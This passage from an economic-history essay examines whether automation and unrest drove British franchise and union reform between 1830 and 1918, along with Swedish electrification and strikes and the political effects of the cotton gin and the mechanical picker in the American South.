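| Instrumental variable | 24 points | about 117 | defeat by about 100 |

Only the largest estimate, 24 points, implies that the bill would have failed without the riots. That estimate is also hard to believe. The reformers' average share rose by only 13.7 points between the two elections, from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent, so a 24-point effect would mean that without the riots it would have fallen by about 10 points. The simple comparison explains about a third of the rise, less than the half that Aidt and Franck claim.

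*Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh 2024) makes a similar criticism. Saiegh argues that the simple and instrumental-variable estimates differ because Aidt and Franck ignored how the riots' effect varied from place to place, and assumed that every additional riot had the same effect. In his view, the evidence does not show that the riots played an important part in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution moved voters.

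Taken together, the studies of machines and of votes also do not prove that threshing machines increased support for reform. Caprettini and Voth use differences in rioting that came from soil, while Aidt and Franck use differences that came from distance from Kent. Aidt and Franck's method would work the same way if the first rioters in Kent had been angry about the price of bread rather than machines. Nobody has shown directly that constituencies near more threshing machines swung further towards reform.

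MPs seem to have responded less to rural unrest than voters did. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that violence in towns made MPs somewhat more likely to support the reform bill in the vote of March 1831, but rural violence had no effect. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than violence, and some MPs voted from self-interest, for instance because their county would gain seats. Their earlier study of the reform votes, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found suggestive evidence that unrest influenced Whig MPs, but none that it reduced Tory opposition.

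### Concession or policing?

The riots could have helped the Whigs even if they made no one want to share power. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh argue in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (2023) that landowners near the riots wanted better policing. England had hardly any professional police outside London, so local gentlemen had to guard property themselves and pay for prosecutions. They had long opposed a national force because they thought the Crown would control it. On this account, the Whigs made a stronger state acceptable by first giving Parliament and taxpayers control over its money.

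The fall of the Tory government supports this view. The Duke of Wellington's ministers took no action against the rioters until 11 November 1830 and told magistrates that protecting property was their own responsibility. Four days later the government lost a vote on royal finances and resigned. Cox and colleagues found that county MPs were more likely to vote against Wellington if their constituencies had more rioters. The leader of the Tory rebels, Sir Edward Knatchbull of Kent, opposed parliamentary reform, so he can hardly have wanted to make concessions. The next government, led by Grey, sent troops and set up special courts.

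Spending in towns that later set up police forces also fits the policing account. Those within 10 kilometres of a riot in 1830–31 increased police spending by about 35 per cent more than the others in 1837 and 1838, although the estimate is only marginally significant. Cox and colleagues also looked for signs of fear and found few. MPs from counties with more riots did not speak more about disorder in debates. Biographers describe only five of the 86 county MPs as both fearing revolution and supporting reform. Constituencies near riots did not send more petitions for reform.

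These findings weaken the claim that the riots frightened MPs, but they are less conclusive about voters, whose views were not recorded in speeches. Cox and colleagues write that the press barely covered the early riots and never called them revolutionary, while Aidt and Franck cite research on London papers that found widespread concern about a joint rising of farm labourers and industrial workers. Grey told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A landowner could also have wanted both a police force and a reform that would satisfy the middle class.

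Other causes of reform had little to do with farm labourers. Grey and other leading Whigs had wanted reform long before 1830, partly from conviction and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. The Tories were divided. In 1829 Wellington's government had passed Catholic emancipation, which gave Catholics substantial political rights, and some historians think the resulting anger brought Wellington down. Cox and colleagues found that MPs' views on emancipation did not predict how they voted in November 1830. The quarrel may still have damaged the party, which could not agree on a new leader.

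Revolution abroad made the danger seem more real. In late July 1830, a few days before the riots began, Parisians overthrew King Charles X. The first rioters probably had not heard of it, but most voters had by November, when Belgium was also breaking away from the Netherlands. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution systematically led to pre-emptive reform in their cases, which include nineteenth-century Europe. News from Paris reached the whole country, so it cannot explain why the Whigs did better near the riots, but it could explain some of the national swing that the riots do not account for.

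### An Act that left the labourers out

Despite the election result, the House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and Grey resigned the following May when he could not get it through. Unrest then broke out in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North. King William IV promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, the Tory lords gave way, and it became law on 7 June 1832. Urban protest, some of which middle-class reformers helped to organise, thus had more influence on this last stage than the farm labourers' riots, which had ended a year earlier.

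The Great Reform Act took seats from decayed boroughs and gave them to industrial cities and the counties. In the boroughs it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and in the counties it added tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent. The electorate grew from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. But the Act also removed poor voters who lived outside their borough, and the electorate shrank in a third of the surviving boroughs.

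The Reform Act of 1832 did not give the vote to farm labourers, including those who had burned haystacks, which is hard to reconcile with the threat-of-revolution model. In the numerical example, the elite gives the vote to the people who threaten it, so that those people can protect their own gains. The reformed Parliament passed a New Poor Law in 1834. Cox and colleagues cite research finding that the law brought no gain in welfare and led to more petty crime as people tried to stay out of the workhouse.

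Aidt and Franck adapt the model by arguing that voters feared an alliance between rioting labourers and middle-class radicals who could lead them, and that a limited reform would satisfy the radicals. This is plausible, but the bargain differs from the one Acemoglu and Robinson describe. It explains why an elite would divide its opponents, and does not require the elite to commit itself to redistributing anything to the poor.

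Even so, the case reverses the simple story in which machines weaken democracy by weakening workers. Threshing machines reduced labourers' winter earnings and bargaining power, as step one predicts. But labourers could still riot, and their riots probably helped a party of reform to win power and then seats. To the extent that this chain holds, automation widened the franchise because it made workers' lives worse. In Boix's account of the Detroit years, by contrast, technology helped democracy by making workers better off.

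Revolt alone was not enough to win reform, as the Luddites had revolted without winning any. Cox and colleagues compared how often newspapers mentioned riots and parliamentary reform in the eighty years before the reform crisis, and found no relationship between the two. The labourers of 1830 rioted when the Tories were divided and a party that already wanted reform was ready to take office.

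## Votes and unions in Britain, 1838 to 1918

More than four in five British men could not vote after the Reform Act of 1832. By 1918 nearly all men could, unions were legal, and wages bought far more than they had in the weavers' worst years. For Acemoglu and Johnson, these improvements show that workers can share in the gains from machines once they have some power. They argue that railways created new tasks for drivers, guards, clerks and engineers instead of only taking over old ones, and that later industries did the same. In their account, factories and cities also brought workers together, which made it easier to form unions and campaign for the vote. With unions and votes, workers could make employers share their profits.

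In Boix's account, pay improved before Britain became a full democracy. Until pay improved, he argues, Britain's rulers would extend the vote only to better-off townsmen, whose demands were moderate. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument depends on at least part of the improvement in pay coming after workers gained power.

### The union ban and the People's Charter

Parliament banned unions in 1799 and softened the law slightly in 1800, as the Tony Blair Institute's *The Industrial Revolution, Politics and Public Policy* (2019) recounts. It repealed the ban in 1824, but strikes followed, and an 1825 law restored some of the restrictions. Workers could now bargain together over wages and hours, but they could go to prison for "molesting" or "obstructing" anyone during a strike, and magistrates could read those words broadly. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to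 transportation to Australia for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union.

Many workers concluded that they would get nothing from a Parliament they did not elect. In 1838 radicals in London published the People's Charter, which demanded a vote for every man over 21, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for MPs and an end to the rule that MPs must own property. Its supporters, the Chartists, collected about 1.3 million signatures on a petition. On 12 July 1839 the House of Commons refused to consider it by 235 votes to 46.

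A second petition, in 1842, had more than three million signatures but also failed. That summer, strikes against wage cuts spread through the industrial districts, and strikers pulled the plugs from steam boilers to stop work in the mills, not to get rid of the engines. The Chartists tried again in April 1848, while revolutions were under way across Europe. The government filled London with troops and special constables, and the Chartist leaders called off their march on Parliament. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, quote Prince Albert's comment the next day: "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke."

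Machines had some part in Chartism, since many handloom weavers and stocking knitters joined it. But the movement grew in slumps and shrank when trade revived, while the number of power looms and steam engines rose in good years and bad. Its defeat is also hard to explain with the threat-of-revolution model. Chartism was the largest mass movement of the century, but it did not win the vote for anyone, and Parliament did not widen the franchise again until 19 years after the last great Chartist demonstration.

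### Pay rose before the laws changed

Wages had already begun to rise while the Chartists were losing.

| Years | Unions and votes | Rise in real consumption wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1820 | Unions illegal; about 12% of men can vote | 2% |
| 1820–1830 | Parliament repeals the ban on unions (1824) | 2% |
| 1830–1850 | First Reform Act (1832); Chartists defeated | 30% |
| 1850–1900 | Wider franchise (1867, 1884); union laws (1871, 1875) | roughly 90% |

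The first three rows use Crafts's index. The last combines it with Allen's figure for 1840 to 1900, so it is approximate. On these numbers, real wages grew by about 14 per cent a decade between 1830 and 1850. The improvement began when fewer than one man in five could vote and a striker could easily be imprisoned. Wages grew at about the same average rate over the next fifty years, which brought the new votes and union laws.

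Politics may also have helped through the price of bread. The manufacturing towns that wanted the Corn Laws repealed gained seats in Parliament in 1832, and repeal in 1846 made bread cheaper. But cheaper bread explains only part of the rise in real wages. Crafts's real product wage, which depends much less on food prices, rose by a third between 1830 and 1850.

After 1867, the order of events fits Acemoglu and Johnson's argument better. The Reform Act of 1867 added 88 per cent to the electorate, mostly by giving the vote to working men in towns. That year, judges also ruled that a union could not use the law to recover money from an official who had kept it, because unions existed to restrain trade. A Liberal government reversed this in 1871, giving unions legal standing and protecting their funds, though it kept tight limits on picketing. In 1875 a Conservative government legalised peaceful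 picketing and stopped sending workers to prison merely for breaking their contracts. Both parties now needed working men's votes, and these reforms are the clearest case in the period of votes adding to workers' bargaining power.

The effect of these laws on wages is harder to find. Only about one and a half million people, roughly a tenth of all employees, belonged to unions in 1892. Membership doubled to about four million between 1900 and 1913, but real wages hardly grew. A defender of the argument could reply that unions had power before these laws were passed. Skilled engineers, for example, formed a national union in 1851, and the wage rates that unions won often applied to other men in the same trade. But employers locked the engineers out the next year and beat them, and few workers at the time had such scarce skills.

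### Why Parliament widened the franchise

Parliament extended the vote in 1867 without the kind of rebellion that had forced governments to act elsewhere. Lizzeri and Persico think many existing voters stood to gain from a larger electorate. When the electorate is small, a politician can win by giving jobs, contracts or cash to the people who might change sides. In a large electorate, winning votes this way costs more than providing something that benefits everyone, such as clean water.

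Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend and 100 voters, of whom 70 always support the same party and 30 might switch. If the money is spent on favours for those 30, each gets about £33. If it is spent on a sewer, every voter gets a benefit worth £15. A politician who wants to win the 30 will therefore offer favours, and the other 70 will get nothing. If the electorate grows to 300, of whom 90 might switch, the favours shrink to about £11 each and the sewer becomes the better offer. The original 70 would then each gain £15, so they have reason to support a larger electorate even if nobody is threatening them, and they have enough votes in the old one to approve it.

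British cities needed sewers. Bradford's population grew by 78 per cent in the 1820s, and in the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 62,000 people in 1848–49. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on drains, water and paving. Poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, which would be surprising if the elite had widened the franchise mainly to buy off the poor.

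However, most of the sewers were built after the vote was extended. Local authorities asked the Treasury for £11 million in sanitary loans between 1848 and 1870 and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897. Lizzeri and Persico themselves cite historians who blame the delay on a "shopocracy" of small ratepayers, who had kept borough councils from spending. Existing voters who refused to pay for sewers are unlikely to have extended the vote in order to get them, and it is simpler to suppose that the new voters wanted the sewers.

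In this explanation, automation matters only because it made cities grow. Mills drew people to Bradford and Manchester, but a town that grew as fast through hand trades would have had equally foul water.

#### Party and inequality

Party rivalry explains the events of 1866 and 1867 better. The Liberals proposed a modest extension of the vote in 1866, and rebels in their party helped the Conservatives defeat it. The Conservatives then took office without a majority, and in 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, their leader in the Commons, secured an Act that extended the vote further than the Liberal bill would have. He wanted to keep his party in power and his opponents divided, but the new electorate soon voted the Liberals in.

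Pressure also came from outside Parliament. *Defining the Victorian Nation*, by Hall, McClelland and Rendall, describes a reform movement that gained strength in the more urban society of the 1850s and 1860s. But the Chartists had applied more pressure and failed, so the division among politicians was probably decisive.

Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing from Within*, used 300 parliamentary votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918 to estimate the share of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. In 1839, for example, about 19 per cent of men had the vote, and the Chartist petition would have given it to practically all of them. The midpoint is 59 per cent, so an MP who supported the petition presumably preferred a figure above that, and one who opposed it preferred a figure below. By combining many such votes, they could place MPs of different generations on one scale.

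From the 1840s to the 1910s, other things being equal, Liberal MPs wanted a franchise more than 50 percentage points wider than Conservative MPs did. Within each party, MPs from constituencies with very unequal earnings preferred a narrower franchise than those from fairly equal ones, by 9 points among Liberals and 13 among Conservatives. Earnings inequality peaked around the middle of the nineteenth century and then fell until the First World War, while the share of men with the vote rose from about 17 per cent to 33 per cent in 1867 and 55 per cent in 1884. Boix's theory predicts this pattern.

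The method assumes that an MP wants the same franchise throughout his career, so it would miss a Conservative who changed his mind in 1867. The earnings data also leave out income from property and give everyone in an occupational group the same pay. Basu and colleagues did not measure the use of machines. They attribute much of the change in MPs' views to there being fewer unskilled farm labourers and more craftsmen, foremen, factory hands and skilled farmers. Automation on farms and in mills contributed to that shift, but so did railways, imported food and the growth of towns.

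The dates are also a problem for Boix's larger argument. He attributes the levelling of incomes to electricity and the assembly line, but in Britain incomes began to level decades before either, and more than half of men had the vote before Henry Ford built his first car.

#### Land against industry

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, reverse Boix's reasoning. They argue that democracy comes from newly rich people who fear that a government of landowners will take their money, and has little to do with the rich fearing the poor. Industrial growth enriches a middle class and increases income inequality, so democracy should be more likely where incomes are unequal, but less likely where a few families own most of the land. Britain's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person receives all the income, was 0.51 in 1867. China's was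 0.24 in 1880, because nearly everybody was equally poor, and China did not democratise. Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization*, found the same two patterns in data from many countries.

The two theories could both be right about the facts in Britain, although they seem to contradict each other. Income inequality can be high and still be falling, and pay can become more equal among workers while profits grow. The theories differ more seriously over motives, and the 1832 Act fits Ansell and Samuels's theory much better than the later Acts do. The mill owners of Manchester, a rising group without representation, gained it in 1832. The men who gained the vote in 1867 and 1884 were mostly workers with little property for anyone to seize. Basu and colleagues also found that MPs from farming constituencies were not consistently more hostile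 to a wider franchise, though MPs who owned land were slightly more hostile.

Technology matters in this explanation because invention can shift wealth from land to industry. But in this case machines gave one wealthy minority the means to challenge another, and whether they also replaced workers is barely relevant.

#### The army and the vote of 1918

The last large step came during the First World War. Britain relied on volunteers until January 1916, when it began to conscript unmarried men. That October the government called a parliamentary conference on electoral reform, and in January 1917 the conference recommended a vote for all men. Most Conservatives who had opposed such a change in 1909 now supported it. MPs' earlier records explained almost 80 per cent of the variation in their votes on the franchise just before the war, but only 50 per cent by June 1917.

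Basu and colleagues argue that the government could no longer exclude men it needed in the trenches and the factories, especially after strikes at home and revolution in Russia. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of theories of democracy's rise, von Knebel likewise notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. War explains the timing of the 1918 Act well, but not why the typical Liberal MP had favoured a vote for nearly all men since 1906, or how more than half of men already had it.

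Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, report that over the past century taxes became much more progressive when countries mobilised for mass warfare, and that without a war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government regularly led to large tax increases on the rich. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that such comparisons between countries cannot show why war had this effect. Even so, they give reason not to assume that workers could use the vote to secure a share of the gains as soon as they had it.

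Automation played no obvious part in the decision of 1917. If anything, the war made the government more dependent on large numbers of people, because machine guns and shells did not reduce its need for soldiers and required workers to make them.

Schooling is also unlikely to have caused the earlier reforms, because mass schooling mostly came after the franchise was widened. Only 40 per cent of ten-year-olds attended school full time in 1870, three years after the second Reform Act, and nearly all did by 1900. Literacy is a more plausible cause, since about two-thirds of bridegrooms could already sign their names in 1840, and the Chartists had a flourishing press.

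### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

In Britain machines, cities and unions spread at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Sweden offers a cleaner test, at least for bargaining power. The Swedish state built large hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east and planned a power line to connect them. Parishes between the two got electricity early because of where the waterfalls were, regardless of what their employers or workers wanted.

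Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, used this accident of geography to study strikes in 2,470 parishes between 1900 and 1920. They compared 192 parishes along the route with the rest of the country, before and after the power arrived. The two groups had similar numbers of strikes before connection. After connection, the number of strikes plus one rose by about 11 per cent. The measure adds one because most parishes had no strikes. For a parish with the average of 0.3 strikes, the increase is roughly 0.15 strikes, or about 50 per cent.

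Most of the increase in strikes came from workers demanding higher pay, and much less from workers resisting pay cuts or layoffs. Molinder and colleagues could identify only two strikes in the entire record that aimed to keep out a new technology. The workforce in parishes connected to electricity grew by about 11 per cent while the share of people in farming fell, and the extra strikes occurred in places that already had industry. Electricity seems to have made workers harder to replace, and they used that advantage to demand higher pay.

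Swedish farm workers did not strike significantly more, though electric motors were taking over threshing and other jobs on large estates. Their response contrasts sharply with that of the English labourers in 1830. Displaced workers may have found jobs in the new factories, but farm workers were also badly organised and had no lasting national union until 1918, so some may have had grievances and no means of pressing them.

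Molinder and colleagues did not measure wages, so it is unclear how many of the strikes succeeded. Some of the increase in strikes may reflect growth in industry and the number of workers. When they divided the strikes by sector, their estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between demands for more pay and protests against losses. Their design also cannot be used to study the franchise, which changed for all of Sweden at once. The study is still the best evidence here that a new technology can strengthen workers, and the technology did so while replacing some of them on farms.

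### Power, technology or productivity?

A rough calculation shows how much of the rise in British wages needs an explanation other than productivity. The figures for 1780–1840 include Crafts's corrections, and those for 1840–1900 are Allen's.

| Years | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| 1840–1900 | 1.07% | 1.34% |

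If wages had grown only as fast as output after 1840, they would have risen by 1.07 per cent a year, four-fifths of their actual rate. Wage growth was about 1.06 percentage points higher than in the earlier period, but faster productivity growth can account for only half of that increase. The other half came from wages catching up with output after lagging behind it.

At least two causes besides union power could also explain that second half. Allen's explanation is that Britain had finally built enough machines and houses for its growing population. The other is cheap food, first from the repeal of the Corn Laws and then from American grain, which raised what wages could buy even if employers paid no more. Since the catching up was well under way by 1850, before the second Reform Act and the union laws, capital and cheap food probably contributed more than votes and unions did.

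Acemoglu and Johnson could still claim some of the first half if workers' power had pushed inventors towards more useful machines. That claim is the boldest part of their account of the nineteenth century and has the least evidence. British railways were spreading in the 1830s and 1840s, under a Parliament that would not discuss the Charter, and steam contributed most to growth between 1850 and 1870, when most workers still had no vote. Investors built railways to make money, and the railways created new jobs as a result.

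## Two cotton machines in the American South

The enslaved people who grew cotton for Britain's mills could not look for another employer, as a nineteenth-century British worker who disliked his pay at least could. Two machines changed how the American South produced cotton, and they seem to have had opposite political effects. The cotton gin of 1793 helped slavery spread, while the mechanical picker, which went on sale in 1948, may have helped end the system of racial control that followed slavery.

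### The gin and the demand for slaves

Cotton seeds must be removed from the fibre, or lint, before it can be spun. Sea Island cotton had smooth seeds that a simple roller gin could remove, but in the United States it grew well only near the coast. Upland cotton grew inland, but its fuzzy seeds clung to the lint. According to *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, cleaning a pound of lint by hand took hours. Eli Whitney's 1793 gin pulled the lint off the seeds with metal teeth and could clean more than 50 pounds a day.

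A rough calculation shows why the gin increased the demand for field workers. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, estimate that the average slave picked 28 pounds of raw cotton a day in 1801. About a quarter of that, or 7 pounds, was lint. If hand cleaning took five hours a pound, a day's picking took 35 hours to clean. With a gin, it took about an hour and a half. Lint became much cheaper to produce, so planters could sell far more of it, and most of the remaining work was in the fields. Cheap yarn increased the demand for British handloom weavers in the same way.

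The American cotton crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) reports that output grew sixtyfold and output per worker fourfold between 1800 and 1860. These figures imply that about fifteen times as many people were growing cotton in 1860 as in 1800. Most of them were slaves, and by the 1850s slave plantations produced roughly 95 per cent of the crop.

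Slavery also moved west with cotton. The original southern states grew more than 95 per cent of the crop at the start of the century but less than a quarter by 1859. The Eli Whitney Museum, in *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*, notes that the boom contributed to the expulsion of Native American tribes, whose land then went to cotton. The boom also made planters more powerful. The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, so a growing enslaved population gave slave states more votes in Congress.

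Slave prices show that owners received the gains. Between 1804 and 1860 the real price of a male slave in his prime rose by 1.9 per cent a year, nearly tripling, even though cotton was getting cheaper. A buyer paid for the income he expected from a person's work, minus the cost of keeping that person alive and under control. Competition for labour therefore raised the prices owners paid each other instead of raising wages.

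The first link in the productivity bandwagon held, because better technology increased the demand for labour. The second link, from demand to wages, did not exist. Acemoglu and Johnson see the gin as a case of technology enriching the powerful where workers have no rights. They also point out that higher productivity can even lower pay if employers can use force, because violence becomes more profitable when each extra pound of cotton it extracts earns the owner more.

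The cotton gin harmed enslaved people by making their work more valuable to their enslavers. In the usual account, automation hurts workers by making their work less valuable, which is how the power loom hurt handloom weavers.

Whitney's own machine may have mattered less than its fame suggests. AI Impacts, in *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, estimates that it brought 10 to 25 years' worth of progress at once in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Olmstead and Rhode cite the historian Angela Lakwete, who argued that cleaning was less of a bottleneck than people generally think. Given British mills' demand for cotton, another gin would probably have opened the interior to cotton growing sooner or later. That demand, as well as the machine, made slavery more profitable.

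### Seeds or whips

In her review for the Cato Institute, McCloskey complains that Acemoglu and Johnson, when they connect capitalism with slavery, rely on the "King Cotton" school of historians, who treat slave-grown cotton as a foundation of industrial capitalism. Olmstead and Rhode (2018), in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, accuse three of the school's leading members, Sven Beckert, Walter Johnson and Edward Baptist, of mishandling historical evidence.

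The sharpest dispute concerns cotton picking, which limited how much a plantation could grow. Around 1800 a slave could pick only about half the acreage he or she could plant and tend. In *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (2015), a guest post on the history blog The Junto, Baptist defended his view that intense coercion caused an enormous rise in picking efficiency between 1800 and 1860. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes his argument, planters set quotas, kept raising them and whipped people who missed them, so slaves learned to pick faster.

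Olmstead and Rhode agree that picking rates rose steeply. They collected 704,800 daily records of the cotton that 6,200 enslaved people picked on 142 plantations, and found that the average rose from 28 pounds a day in 1801 to 114 in 1862. But they attribute most of the rise to better plants. In 1806 a Mississippi planter brought back seed from Mexico City, and breeders crossed it with local types. The new varieties had bigger bolls, the pods that hold the fibre, and workers could pull the cotton out more easily.

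Olmstead and Rhode tested several other explanations. Larger plantations had faster pickers, but this advantage disappeared in comparisons of the same plantations over time. Better land in the west explains only part of the rise, because picking rates also more than doubled in the old cotton states between 1811 and 1862. If planters had simply become more skilful at forcing people to work, picking should also have sped up on Sea Island plantations, where the plants changed less, but it hardly did.

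The Sea Island comparison is useful but limited. It covers only 12 plantations, and many coastal planters organised work differently, giving each slave a fixed task for the day. Another comparison is more convincing because it follows the same people on the same plantation. In Louisiana in 1847, 58 slaves picked a new variety called Mastodon on four days and other cotton on the remaining 82. After allowing for the time of year, they picked 32 per cent more on the Mastodon days. Five successive improvements of that size would quadruple the picking rate.

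Coercion was still harsh. The same plantation records and memoirs describe overseers who weighed each person's cotton in the evening and gave ten, twenty or fifty lashes to those who had picked too little. Overseers could use force to keep people working as fast as they were able, while better plants raised the amount they could pick. An overseer who raised the quota with each new variety would have left the pickers no benefit from the easier work.

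The dispute affects how historians explain productivity growth and how much of the Industrial Revolution they can attribute to violence. If Olmstead and Rhode are right, much of the growth after 1800 came from plant breeding rather than from a machine or violence. But both sides agree that the workers were slaves, and under either explanation they received no share of the gains. McCloskey's objection therefore does not refute Acemoglu and Johnson's conclusion on that point.

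### Why planters opposed welfare

The Civil War ended slavery, but growing cotton still required manual work, and southern planters still had ways to hold down the cost of labour. By 1900 most southern states had taken the vote from Black citizens through poll taxes and literacy tests. Vagrancy laws made it illegal to be without work and housing, and other laws barred planters from hiring away each other's workers. Many Black families worked as sharecroppers, farming a plot in return for part of the crop.

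The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (1993) that planters also secured workers' loyalty by offering them protection. They describe this paternalism as an unwritten contract in which workers gave faithful service and planters provided things that money could not easily buy, above all protection from violence. Loyal workers needed less supervision and were less likely to leave before the harvest. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, planters belonged to the privileged class that made and enforced the hostile laws from which workers needed protection.

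Government help threatened this arrangement, because a family with a public pension or unemployment pay would depend less on its landlord. Alston and Ferrie (1985) argue in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* that southern legislators resisted the welfare programmes of the 1930s because they wanted to keep farm labour cheap and dependent. Landowners had enough political power to keep such programmes out of the South. Once machines could harvest cotton, planters no longer needed a large, loyal workforce and so, Alston and Ferrie argue, had less reason to oppose federal welfare.

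If this is right, the gin and the picker both changed politics by changing how much employers gained from coercing workers. The gin made coerced workers more valuable, so their owners had more reason to keep them coerced. The picker made such workers less valuable, which weakened a reason for repression. This is the opposite of the argument that workers lose political ground when employers stop needing them, and it applies only where employers hold workers by force or deny them alternatives.

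Yet the planters' need for workers had also given those workers some protection. A planter who relied on hand pickers had a reason to shield them from a mob, and he risked losing part of his crop if he evicted a family. Picking machines removed these incentives, so mechanisation could make individual workers more vulnerable while it weakened opposition to welfare in Congress.

### Did workers leave before the machines came?

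Alston and Ferrie's argument holds only if machines changed what planters wanted. But workers may have left first, forcing planters to buy machines. In that case, mechanization was partly a result of Black southerners' escape from the old system.

Tractors could prepare and plant cotton fields well before the 1930s, but southern farmers hardly used them. The economist Warren Whatley blamed labour contracts as well as low wages. Because planters needed many workers for the harvest, they kept sharecroppers on the land all year. A tractor could do their work in spring, but the planter still had to keep them for the autumn, so it saved him little. Whatley argued that these annual contracts also delayed the invention of a mechanical picker.

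The Mississippi flood of 1927 tested how planters responded when they lost their workers. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, but local planters effectively controlled them. In May the National Guard whipped 21 Black workers who had tried to escape from one camp. Many families never returned to the plantations.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar unflooded counties in the same states. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by about 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and the difference lasted until 1970. By 1940 farmers in the flooded counties had invested substantially more in machinery and equipment.

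Hornbeck and Naidu's results are good evidence that scarce labour led farmers to adopt machines. The gap in machinery widened over several decades after the flood. If the flood had encouraged investment simply by destroying old equipment, spending should have jumped at once and then levelled off. They also found no similar change in counties near other large southern rivers.

They also found no substantial immediate rise in farmland values, which suggests that landowners did not expect to profit from losing their workers. That fits the planters' efforts to bring people back from the camps. The finding supports step three of the argument, that power shapes technology, because a system that kept workers cheap and tied to the land had made machinery unattractive. It also fits Allen's view that employers mechanise when labour becomes expensive, since law and violence had helped keep labour cheap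 in the South.

#### The picker after 1948

The flood came two decades before farmers could buy a mechanical picker, so it cannot settle what happened later. The machine pulled cotton from the plant with rotating, barbed spindles. International Harvester began commercial production in April 1948, and its use spread from west to east. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, report the cost of each method, in cents per pound of lint at 1960 prices:

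| Region | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (Arizona, California, New Mexico) | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

In 1949 picking cotton by machine was already much cheaper than picking by hand in the West, where growers hired seasonal labour instead of keeping tenants. Western fields were also flat and dry, which suited the machines, so this cost difference does not prove that the plantation system delayed mechanisation. In the Southeast, picking by hand was still slightly cheaper, and farmers there used almost no mechanical pickers until the 1960s.

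The number of hand pickers would fall whether better jobs in factories drew them away or machines replaced them. In the first case farmers would have to raise pay to keep the remaining pickers, while in the second they could lower it. Between 1949 and 1964 the real piece rate for picking fell by 31 per cent, twice as much as the price of cotton did. This is strong evidence that the demand for pickers was shrinking faster than the supply in those years.

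Economists still disagree about how much of the change the machine caused. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 per cent to cheaper machines. *The Second Great Emancipation* (Holley 2000) argues that farmers in the Delta mechanised after their workers had moved away, and puts the shares at 60 and 40 per cent. Grove and Heinicke, who also allowed for cotton prices and farm programmes, found that cheaper machines explained at least half of the decline. When they used Peterson and Kislev's method, the machine's share fell to 10 per cent.

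Some of the disagreement comes from the periods studied. Peterson and Kislev started in 1930, so they had to estimate what machine harvesting would have cost before the machines were sold. Their period also included the Second World War, when factories and the army took workers from the fields. According to the economic historian Gavin Wright, other jobs pulled people out of cotton in the 1940s, and people were pushed out in the 1950s. That sequence fits both the wartime labour shortage and the later fall in picking pay.

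These estimates concern jobs rather than migration. Some pickers who lost work stayed in the same county for years, while others left the South for reasons unrelated to cotton, including segregation. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker alone.

### Machines, the civil rights movement and federal law

Grove and Heinicke extend Alston and Ferrie's argument from welfare to civil rights. They suggest that mechanisation reduced southern politicians' incentive to block civil rights laws and their enforcement. Holley also thinks the machine opened the way for the civil rights movement, even though he believes the workers left before it arrived.

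The timing gives this claim only limited support. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began their bus boycott in 1955, when farmers in the state still picked nearly all their cotton by hand. The civil rights movement was also strong in towns, where people did not depend on a planter for work. Most southern politicians kept opposing it after the machines arrived. In 1964 only one of the 22 senators from the former Confederate states voted for the Civil Rights Act, which banned segregation in public places and discrimination in employment.

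Wright gives much more credit to the movement and the federal laws it won. The timing of Black workers' pay gains supports him. Grove and Heinicke cite research by the economist James Heckman, who found that Black workers made little progress relative to white workers within each region before 1965. By then machines had been spreading through the cotton fields for more than fifteen years. If mechanisation had been enough to break down discrimination, the gains should have started earlier.

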